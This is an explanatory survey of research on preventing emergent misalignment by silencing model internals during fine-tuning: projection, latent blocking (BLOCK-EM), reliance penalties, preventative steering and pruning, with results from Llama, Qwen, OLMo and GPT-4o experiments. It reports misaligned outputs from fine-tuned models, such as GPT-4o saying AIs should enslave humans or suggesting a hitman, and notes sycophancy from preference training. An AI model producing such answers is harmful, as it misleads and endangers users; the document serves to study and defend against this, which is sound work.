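# Side effects of silencing internal components during training to fix one behaviour

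## Directions, neurons and fine-tuning: the background

Developers silence internal components during training to try to stop a neural network from developing an unwanted behaviour. They find the parts of the model that carry the behaviour, then remove, block or penalise those parts' contribution. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and use small and mid-sized open models and toy networks.

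In a typical case, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026, *BLOCK-EM*) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. The model learned to give incorrect financial advice, as intended, but it also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to money. On a separate set of general prompts, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40%. They then compared the model's internals before and after fine-tuning, picked out 20 features that seemed to drive the change, and trained the original model again on the same data with a penalty for strengthening those features.

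The setting is artificial, since nobody wants a model that gives bad financial advice. It is still a hard test, because the developer has to keep this narrow behaviour and stop only its spread. The advice in such datasets can be fairly subtle. For example, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which also uses financial questions, lists putting emergency funds into volatile assets and borrowing to speculate.

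Silencing features during training raises three questions. Which other abilities get worse? Do other parts of the model take over the silenced features' function? Does the unwanted behaviour return if training continues or someone trains the model again later?

### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list at a given layer is an activation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and uses 5,120 numbers per token. Each layer computes a contribution from the list and adds it to the existing values. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because layers add to the total rather than replace it, an early layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless something cancels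 it.

A layer's contribution comes from its attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. The MLP's hidden units are the neurons, and each outputs a single number, its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Silencing a neuron means holding its activation at zero, so that the layer stops adding that vector.

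A concept need not have a neuron to itself. It may correspond to a direction, a vector of length one in the space of activations, and the activation's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The arithmetic is easy to follow in a model with only two numbers per activation. Let h = (3, 4) be an activation and v = (1, 0) the direction of some concept. The dot product h · v is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so the concept is present at strength 3. To silence it by projection, subtract that part:

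h − (h · v)v = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4).

The second number does not change. Activations of (7, 4) and (−2, 4) would also become (0, 4), so a later layer that takes only this activation as input would receive the same input in all three cases.

In a real model, the directions are rarely all at right angles to one another. A space of 5,120 dimensions has room for only 5,120 perpendicular directions, and a language model may well need more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of small networks trained on artificial data, found that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature is active only rarely. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference because the directions overlap slightly. Removing one therefore also removes a little of its neighbours.

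### Reading a concept from activations

The simplest way to get a direction is to take a difference of means. Suppose the activations average (5, 2) on responses that show some trait and (1, 2) on responses that do not. The difference is (4, 0), and scaling it to length one gives (1, 0), the v of the example above. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automated this by generating prompts that elicit, say, evil and non-evil responses and comparing the activations behind each.

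A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to detect a concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the linear form as g(z) = ⟨z, v⟩ + b, the dot product of the activation z with a vector v, plus a constant b.

Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need someone to name the concept first. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a very large dictionary. Each latent has its own direction in activation space. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, applied an SAE with 2.1 million latents to OpenAI's GPT-4o and found a latent they named "toxic persona". When they added its direction to the activations of the ordinary GPT-4o, an operation known as steering,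 the model gave misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the activations of versions that had already become misaligned suppressed such answers. The 20 features in the financial case are also SAE latents, at the twentieth of Llama's 32 layers.

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and superposition was the leading explanation for such mixtures. Work in 2026 challenged this view of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its standard examples, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative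 activations are counted separately, though the figure depends on what counts as a single thing. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) still find some neurons that are genuinely mixed.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron can do unrelated jobs at different times. One neuron they studied in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both for questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel and for questions about a password cracker called John the Ripper. A developer who silenced it to suppress talk of password cracking would also interfere with the model's answer about the Gospel.

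### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small dataset. The training procedure repeatedly calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the error (the gradient) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts with example responses, raising the probability of those responses token by token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each score is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written example.

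Many of these experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and train a small correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is the rank. Full fine-tuning of a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix adjusts about 26 million weights, while a rank-32 adapter trains 327,680 and a rank-1 adapter trains 10,240. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of both ranks on risky financial advice, and even the rank-1 adapter produced a large spike in misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

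### Emergent misalignment

The financial model showed emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds two conditions. The bad behaviour has to appear on prompts, and in content, outside the training domain, and it has to be more than a loss of capability. A model trained on bad medical advice does not qualify if it only gives more bad medical advice.

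*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original discovery. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. When asked ordinary questions, the resulting model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or told someone fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Wang and colleagues later produced the same effect by training on bad advice in many fields, including personal finance, and by reinforcement learning with a grader that favoured wrong answers.

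To measure these percentages, researchers usually have a second language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nadaf points out that the insecure-code model had a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall rate can differ widely in which bad behaviours they show. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and it is safer to compare a treated model with its own control.

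The effect also depends on conditions that have little to do with the bad advice itself. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on data that was half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one, trained on risky financial advice, became notably misaligned, at 18%. Repair is equally sensitive to such conditions. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment of an insecure-code model with 200 benign samples. Rao and colleagues at first found that a misaligned model recovered after about 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the quick recovery largely disappeared once they matched the lengths.

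Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour so broadly. Domingues and colleagues sort the explanations into three groups. In the first, the model already contains something like a misaligned persona, carried by a few directions, and fine-tuning strengthens it. The second group attributes the change to the intent implied by the training data. Betley and colleagues lean towards this explanation because the same insecure code did not have the effect when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Nadaf did not find that difference in the answers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where the teaching version produced, if anything, slightly more misalignment. The third group attributes the change to the training process itself. Silencing makes most sense if the persona explanation is right, because it needs a compact target.

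### Silencing at inference and silencing during training

A developer can silence a component at inference, meaning each time the finished model generates text. This doesn't change the weights, so the old behaviour returns as soon as the developer stops silencing the component.

When a component is silenced during training, the weights adapt. Each update is computed with the component already blocked or penalised, so it favours other ways of lowering the error. The model may then learn the narrow task without acquiring the broad behaviour, as the developer wants, or it may acquire the broad behaviour through other components.

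Nadaf compared projecting out the same small set of persona directions during fine-tuning and at generation, using the same model. Fine-tuning on narrow bad advice produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Projecting the directions out throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%, while projecting out a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. Projecting the persona directions out of the finished model, at generation only, removed about 36% of the misalignment. So the directions seem necessary for the behaviour to form, but blocking them after it has formed removes only part of it. Nadaf leaves open whether the rest arises through other mechanisms or whether the projection is less effective at inference. Projecting the directions out during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow task at all, although some of that drop is automatic because Nadaf's measure of the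 task draws on the same alignment ratings.

Steering at inference has given similarly partial results. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its misaligned rate from zero to 40.7%, and steering it toward honesty lowered that rate only to 21–24%. Anthropic found that steering against a bad trait after training reversed it but made the model less capable. Its alternative, preventative steering, adds the trait's direction during training and removes it afterwards. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, the data put less pressure on the weights to learn it. In Anthropic's tests on two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, general ability declined little.

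### Encoding a concept and relying on it

A model can encode information without relying on it, that is, hold the information without using it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a résumé screener, which may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it. Suppose the first number in the earlier example, h = (3, 4), records gender and the second records experience. A screener that scores applicants by the second number alone gives 4 and encodes gender without relying on it. A screener that adds the two numbers does rely on gender, so its score falls from 7 to 4 when projection removes the gender part.

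A probe would detect gender equally well in both screeners, so a successful probe is evidence only that a screener encodes gender. To test whether the screener relies on gender, one changes the applicant's gender, keeps everything else fixed and checks whether the score changes.

The distinction affects what a developer should silence. A model has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it, so projecting harmfulness out of the activations to stop harmful answers could also remove the information that refusals depend on. Fel and colleagues therefore make reliance a separate training target. They penalise how much the output changes when the concept changes, but allow the concept to stay in the activations.

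## How a component is silenced during training

In the forward pass of each training step, the model computes its activations layer by layer to make a prediction, and the training procedure measures the error. In the backward pass, the procedure works back from that error through the same layers to find the gradient for each weight. A developer can silence a component by changing the activations in the forward pass, adding a penalty to the error, or setting some weights to zero.

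The choice also affects what the developer deploys. A penalty applies only during training, so it leaves an ordinary model. If the method changes the activations instead, the developer can keep that change in the deployed model or remove it, and the model may behave quite differently with and without it.

### Projection during fine-tuning

Projection needs a layer and one or more directions. The developer makes the directions perpendicular to one another and of length one, then sets them side by side as the columns of a matrix A. Whenever the model computes an activation h at the chosen layer during fine-tuning, the procedure replaces it with

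(I − AAᵀ)h.

Here AAᵀh is the part of h along the chosen directions, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. With a single direction v, the formula reduces to h − (h · v)v, which turned (3, 4) into (0, 4) in the earlier example. Some researchers call the method concept ablation fine-tuning.

The same matrix multiplies the gradient during backpropagation. Suppose the gradient at the projected activation is (5, 2), so the error is sensitive to both numbers in the activation. The first number is zero after projection whatever the earlier layers do, so changing those layers cannot affect the error through it. The gradient that reaches them is (0, 2).

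Fel and colleagues work out the consequences for a two-layer linear model, in which an encoder computes the activation and a head turns it into a prediction. Training leaves both layers' weights along the removed directions unchanged, so all the learning happens in the remaining directions.

Projection therefore preserves the old use of a concept, which matters if the developer removes the projection at deployment. For example, the résumé screener adds gender and experience, with a weight of 1 on each. If the developer projects gender out during training, the weight on gender receives no gradient and stays at 1. Once the projection is removed, the score depends on gender just as it did before, so this screener would need the projection permanently. Emergent misalignment is a more favourable case. The original model gives almost no misaligned answers, so the developer roughly wants the weights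 to keep their original values along the persona directions.

The guarantee is weaker in a real language model. Fel and colleagues show that in a network with a residual stream, only the last layer before the projection is guaranteed to keep its old output along the removed directions. An earlier layer can still change what it writes there, because the layers in between read that output and can carry it into other directions. Layers after the projection can also write along the removed directions again, unless the developer repeats the projection at each of them.

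Projection is blunt, too. It removes the concept whether fine-tuning has strengthened it or the original model was already using it for something harmless.

### Latent blocking

Latent blocking avoids this by penalising only the change from the original model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call their version BLOCK-EM. It needs an SAE for one layer, a frozen copy of the original model, and a short list of latents, each with a label for whether it rises or falls as the model becomes misaligned. (The next section covers how they choose the latents.)

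At each training step, both models process the same example, and the SAE converts their activations at the chosen layer into latents. Call a latent's value z in the model under training and z_base in the frozen copy. For each token, the penalty is

max(0, z − z_base)² for a latent that rises with misalignment, and

max(0, z_base − z)² for a latent that falls.

The procedure adds these up over the listed latents and averages over the tokens of the response, leaving out those of the prompt. The result is L_block, and training minimises

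L_total = L_SFT + λ L_block,

where L_SFT is the usual fine-tuning error and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a latent rises with misalignment and has the value 2.0 in the frozen copy. If its value in the model under training is 1.5 or 2.0, the penalty is zero. At 2.3 the penalty is 0.09, and at 3.0 it is 1. The penalty has no gradient below 2.0, so training can lower the latent freely. The two models are identical when training begins, so the first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty affects training only after an update has moved a latent past its frozen value in the direction of misalignment.

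Even then, the penalty resists a small excess only weakly, because its slope is twice the excess. If the fine-tuning data push the latent up with a constant force g, the two forces balance when g = 2λ × excess, so the latent settles g/(2λ) above its original value. Raising λ tenfold therefore cuts the excess to a tenth, but no finite λ removes it entirely. This is only a rough picture, since real training has many latents and a changing force. In the experiments, though, L_block stayed near zero throughout training across the values of λ tried.

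When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the same latents but shuffled which were labelled rising or falling, the method suppressed much less misalignment. Penalising only the rising or only the falling latents was also less effective than penalising both.

Latent blocking does not alter the forward pass of the model being trained. It requires an extra forward pass through the frozen copy, but no backward pass, because the copy's weights never change. The penalty's gradient flows back through the SAE to the layer the SAE reads and the layers before it. In the main experiments the SAE reads layer 20 of 32, so layers 21 to 32 receive gradient only from the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and training may change them in ways that work around the constraint. At deployment the developer discards the SAE and the frozen copy and keeps only the fine-tuned weights.

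### One epoch of latent blocking

The main test is the financial one described earlier, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a rank-16 adapter for one pass through the 5,900 examples, which took only about 92 updates of 64 examples each.

They then tested the model on 29 prompts that they had not used to choose the latents, covering topics such as deception, power-seeking and illegal recommendations. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, judged each answer. Each judge either labelled the answer a refusal or incoherent, or graded its misalignment from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as misaligned. Off-topic, sarcastic or absurd answers also counted as incoherent. The results below are averages over the two judges and three training runs.

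| Penalty strength λ | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 40% | low |
| 1,000 | 21% | negligible |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 12% |

The strongest penalty nearly eliminated misaligned answers, but about one answer in eight became incoherent. An incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned, so part of the drop may come from answers that became incoherent instead of misaligned. This can't explain the whole drop, because even if every incoherent answer at λ = 100,000 would otherwise have been misaligned, the misaligned total would be about 15%, well below 40%. Refusals stayed rare at every setting, so the model was not just declining to answer.

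With 29 prompts, each one accounts for about 3.4 percentage points of the misalignment rate. One or two unusual prompts could not explain the difference between 40% and 2.8%, but they could explain a difference of a few points between two settings.

Much of the incoherence seems to come from layers 21 to 32, which the penalty does not reach. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers and trained only the first 20, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its ordinary level, even at λ = 50,000. The model still learned to give bad financial advice about as well as before.

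They also reused the 20 latents from the financial model while fine-tuning on six other kinds of bad data, including health advice, legal advice and code with security holes. At λ = 13,000, averaged over the six, misalignment fell by 93% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, while incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points. Performance on the narrow task fell by a relative 4.14%, so a model that had given the intended bad advice 90% of the time would now do so about 86% of the time. This suggests that different kinds of bad advice strengthen some of the same features. Repeating the procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with new latents for each, also reduced misalignment substantially.

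These results are more impressive because the model has to keep the narrow bad behaviour. In most safety tests, the wanted skill has little to do with the unwanted behaviour. For example, a developer might want a model to stop helping with crimes but stay good at mathematics, and a crude method that suppresses anything harmful could pass. Here, such a method would score well on misalignment but badly on the narrow task, which was roughly the problem with Nadaf's projection.

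Latent blocking applies its penalty on the bad financial answers, so the model has to learn to produce them without strengthening the listed latents. It can do this after one epoch of training. A later section covers whether the broad behaviour returns over several epochs.

### A penalty on reliance

Projection and latent blocking both limit how strongly a concept appears in the activations. Fel and colleagues instead penalise how much the output depends on the concept. The developer supplies a direction v at some layer and a single number s that summarises the output, such as the score a classifier gives to one answer. The penalty is the average over training examples of

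(⟨∇s(z), v⟩ × ⟨z, v⟩)²,

where z is the activation at that layer. The first factor measures how much s would change if the activation moved slightly along v. The second is the activation's own projection onto v, meaning how much of the concept is present. As before, a constant λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the ordinary training error.

In the résumé screener example, z = (3, 4) and the first number represents gender. The screener that scores only experience has a gradient of (0, 1), so the first factor is 0 and the penalty is 0, even though gender is present in the activation. The screener that adds the two numbers has a gradient of (1, 1), so the factors are 1 and 3, their product is 3, and the penalty is 3² = 9. The product equals the drop in the score, from 7 to 4, when projection removed gender. For a nonlinear model, the product only estimates this drop.

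The reliance penalty squares the product, so it treats a screener the same way whichever gender the screener favours. Latent blocking, by contrast, acts only on changes in one direction. The reliance penalty also has no reference model, so it penalises dependence that the original model already had as well as dependence that fine-tuning adds.

The penalty leaves the forward pass unchanged. The backward pass takes more compute because the penalty contains a gradient, which training has to differentiate again. The resulting gradient updates both the layers after z, which determine how s uses the concept, and the layers before z, which determine whether the concept is present. Training can therefore reduce the product either by making the later layers stop using the concept, as intended, or by making the earlier layers stop encoding it along v.

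Fel and colleagues examined this choice in an image classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photographs, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land, so the classifier could succeed using the background alone. They penalised reliance on the background and varied how much gradient could flow through the second factor, ⟨z, v⟩. When they let little through, a probe could still read the background from the activations about as well as after ordinary training. Above a certain level, the original probe abruptly failed. That level was lower when the overall penalty was stronger. A developer who wants to keep the concept readable can block the gradient through the second factor entirely, so that the penalty does not directly push the model to change how much of the concept is present.

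The same penalty works with preference training. Fel and colleagues applied it to OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, to stop DPO from making it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to drop its answer when a user objects. For s they used the preference margin, or how strongly the model favours the better response in a pair over the worse one. The direction v was the difference between the mean activations for replies that gave in to the user and those for replies that held firm, read after layer 17 of 32. They recomputed v every ten updates in case the concept's direction changed during training. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO.

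The deployed model runs on its trained weights, without the penalty. If the method worked as intended, the model still encodes the concept, so a developer can keep monitoring it with a probe.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering has the opposite sign from the other methods, since the developer adds the unwanted trait's direction v during fine-tuning:

h becomes h + cv,

where c sets the strength. At deployment the developer stops adding it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, an independent audit of the method from 2026, describes the usual arrangement: *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) adds the vector to the residual stream at a single layer, and setting c to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning.

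Adding an "evil" direction v to a model during training can keep the model from learning to be evil, because training changes the weights in response to error. Suppose that fitting the bad examples requires a strength of 3 along v, and the original model supplies 0. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gap of 3 produces error, and the gradient changes the weights until they supply the missing 3. If the developer instead adds 3 from outside, the model already fits that aspect of the data, so no error is left to push the weights along v. When the developer removes the addition, the strength returns to 0.

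The same arithmetic shows why c needs tuning. With c = 2, the weights still learn 1, and that much of the trait remains after training. With c = 5, the weights learn −2 to cancel the surplus, and the deployed model has less of the trait than it started with. A real model will not follow this arithmetic exactly, because the strength of a trait need not rise in proportion to the activation. The audit tried values from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25.

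Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine. One of Anthropic's test datasets consisted of wrong answers to mathematics questions, and ordinary fine-tuning on it made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to invent facts. A method that works on activations has an advantage with such data, because the data contains no obviously evil content for a filter to remove.

Unlike projection, preventative steering passes the full gradient back to earlier layers, because adding a constant to h does not change the derivative of the sum with respect to h. The weights can still move along v, but the gradient pushes them less in that direction because the error that would have moved them is smaller.

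Fel and colleagues identify a limit to preventative steering in the linear case. If the output is a weighted sum of the activation plus an adjustable constant, training can cancel the added vector by changing only the constant, and it learns the same weights as it would without steering. Removing the vector afterwards shifts every output by the same amount, but the output still depends on the concept just as much. On this analysis, preventative steering suits a trait that training would otherwise add to all outputs, such as a general tendency to flatter. It would do less for a résumé screener whose scores vary with the applicant's gender. Language models are far from linear, so the analysis is a reason for caution about the second kind of use but does not prove that it must fail.

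### Pruning and retraining

Pruning, the oldest of the five procedures, removes part of the network by setting neurons or weights to zero. The developer multiplies the weight matrix W, entry by entry, by a mask Φ that is 0 for entries to be removed and 1 everywhere else. The model then continues training with the remaining parts.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, used this procedure on small language models that label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each one responds to place names and pruned the top half. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of names found and has a maximum of 1. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, pruning lowered F1 from 0.937 to 0.034, and two epochs of retraining raised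 it to 0.915. They retrained the model on the same kind of labelled text, which a model cannot label well without recognising places, so the training directly rewarded recovery. A developer who prunes an unwanted concept and then trains on data that require it can expect similar pressure to relearn it.

Further training can restore a single pruned weight, but usually not a whole pruned neuron. A weight at zero still has a gradient, because the error may fall if the weight changes, so the developer must reapply the mask after each update to keep it at zero. With a low-rank adapter, the original weight stays frozen at zero, but the adapter's correction can add a new value in the same place. If the developer zeroes all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, its output is also zero with the usual activation functions, so its outgoing weights receive no gradient. Its incoming weights receive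 none because nothing downstream depends on them. The neuron stays dead, and any recovery has to come from elsewhere in the network.

Recent work prunes individual weights and far fewer of them. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, score each weight W by

W × ∂L/∂W,

where L is the model's error on an example of the unwanted behaviour. Setting W to zero changes it by −W, so the error changes by approximately −W × ∂L/∂W. If W is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, and removing the weight raises the error by about 0.1. A higher error means the model becomes less likely to produce the bad response, so a weight with a negative score supports the behaviour and is a candidate for pruning.

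Many of these weights also contribute to useful behaviour. Orgad and colleagues therefore compute a second score on harmless instructions, using its absolute value to protect any weight with a large effect in either direction. They prune only weights that rank near the top on the first score but not on the second. For emergent misalignment, the top-ranked weights on the first score made up between 0.001% and 0.01% of all weights, depending on the model and the kind of advice.

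The experiment used datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, each with 6,000 examples. For each dataset, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and had it answer the remaining 1,000 prompts. They computed the scores from those answers, used the scores to prune the original model, and fine-tuned the pruned model. The pruned model showed less emergent misalignment than an unpruned model in every combination of model and dataset, on models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Pruning the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size did not have this effect.

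This method also faces the harder version of the test, because the pruned model should still learn the narrow bad advice. Orgad and colleagues checked this on the same 1,000 prompts they had used for pruning, where any drop in the bad behaviour should be largest. A judge rated how strongly each answer showed the intended bad behaviour, and the pruned and unpruned models scored almost the same after fine-tuning. The removed weights seem to matter for the spread of the behaviour but hardly at all for the behaviour itself.

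At deployment, a pruned model needs no SAE, added vector or projection, because the change is already in its weights. But a zeroed weight is missing from all the model's computations on every input, whereas latent blocking would leave it available for other computations.

Pruning during training can also be used to make a behaviour harder to remove. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) starts with neurons that a model's safe behaviour depends on, which an attacker could disable. The method freezes these neurons and prunes them step by step during fine-tuning, beginning with the most important, so that other neurons have to take over their function. Safety neurons are then spread more widely through the model, and attacks that switch off a small set of them become ineffective. The method depends on the model rebuilding what pruning removes, which a developer trying to eliminate a behaviour wants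 to avoid.

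## How the component to silence is found, and how well it holds the behaviour

Before silencing a component, a developer needs evidence that it helps produce the behaviour. High activation is weak evidence, because a component can be active whenever the behaviour occurs without contributing to it. Researchers therefore change the component and check whether the output changes.

### Causal tracing and its limits

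Causal tracing is an influential early method of this kind. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model, stores facts. The method runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

The clean run processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about and "Seattle" becomes unlikely. The restored run starts with the same noise, but at one chosen token and layer the researcher overwrites the noisy activation with the saved clean one. The later layers then compute as usual. The recovery is

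(p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted),

where p is the probability of "Seattle" in each run. If the three probabilities are 0.9 (clean), 0.1 (corrupted) and 0.5 (restored), the recovery is 0.4/0.8, or one half. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer gives a map of where the model carries the fact.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came through the MLPs. Restoring an MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name. They then built an editing method, ROME, that changes one MLP weight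 matrix to alter a fact, for example to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that they had correctly located where facts are recalled.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact to certain layers shows where to edit it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine layers. If so, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing had found that fact. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was near zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

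This is partly because ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning restricted to one layer, and other goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to silencing. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

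Hase and colleagues argue that tracing finds where the model carries a fact on its way to the output, while an edit only has to override that fact somewhere. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. They found this puzzling because swapping layers badly damages a model, which suggests that where information enters the residual stream matters.

More recent work by Shone and Dunlap helps explain the result. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. If so, a vector added at one layer could often substitute for one added at another. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A trace can therefore find one important path to an answer while other paths remain.

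Hase and colleagues' result suggests testing a candidate component with an intervention close to the planned one, instead of relying on a map of where information flows. But they studied short factual prompts and edits to finished models, so location may still matter when a developer constrains training.

### How BLOCK-EM selects its latents

The selection procedure in the latent-blocking method described earlier partly does this. Ustaomeroglu and Qu narrow about 131,000 SAE latents at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct down to 20. They first have to fine-tune a copy of the model on the bad financial advice without any penalty, which produces the misalignment they want to prevent. They then compare this copy with the original on 44 general prompts designed to elicit unsafe behaviour.

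**Activation shift.** For each latent k, they compute

Δ_k = (average value in the misaligned copy) − (average value in the original),

averaging over all tokens and prompts. They keep the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most. This step is cheap, because one set of forward passes through each model covers every latent. But it finds only correlations. A latent may have shifted because the answers became shorter or blunter, for instance, with no effect on whether they are harmful.

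**Induce-and-repair steering**, the next step, tests whether each of the 500 latents can change behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu add the latent's direction to the activation at every token of layer 20. They use a strength of 0.7 times a typical activation's length to steer the original model towards misalignment, and 0.4 times that length to steer the misaligned copy away from it. A latent's score is the rise in misaligned answers in the original plus the fall in the copy. For example, if steering raises the original's rate from 0% to 10% and lowers the copy's from 40% to 25%, the score is 25 points. They keep the 40 highest-scoring rising latents and the 40 highest-scoring falling ones.

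Testing 500 latents in each of two models on 44 prompts, with one answer per prompt, produces 44,000 answers that another model has to judge. Testing many strengths for every latent would require too many answers, so this step uses one fixed strength for each model.

**Calibrated ranking.** Testing every latent at the same strength can misrank them, because one may need a higher strength to have any effect while another may already make the text incoherent. For the shortlisted latents, Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore try strengths from 0 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05, and up to 1.5 for a few promising ones. They measure misalignment at the highest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. For the main set, they keep only latents that can both induce and repair misalignment, then take the 20 with the largest repair effect. Ranking by the sum of both effects works about as well.

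The 20 latents averaged 24 points on the combined score, so a typical one has a real effect but controls only part of the behaviour.

Even this procedure tests the latents by steering finished models, whereas the developer will use them to constrain training. Steering along a direction can make a model misaligned even if fine-tuning would do so through a different one. Checking this requires training with the penalty and comparing the result with runs that penalise other latents.

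### Does the selection matter?

Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran that comparison on the financial data. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, so adding a penalty of this form does not by itself explain the benefit. Penalising the 20 latents with the largest activation shifts, without any steering tests, reduced misalignment, but much less than the full procedure did. Many of the largest shifts apparently accompany misalignment but do not cause it.

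Ustaomeroglu and Qu also varied the number of penalised latents from 1 to 20, adding them in order of their scores. Misalignment fell as more were penalised, with a sharp drop at around 13. Penalising only the three latents added between 10 and 13 gave weak suppression, so the drop seems to depend on covering enough latents at once, rather than on those three being especially important. This would make sense if the latents can partly substitute for one another, because training could then use whichever ones were not penalised.

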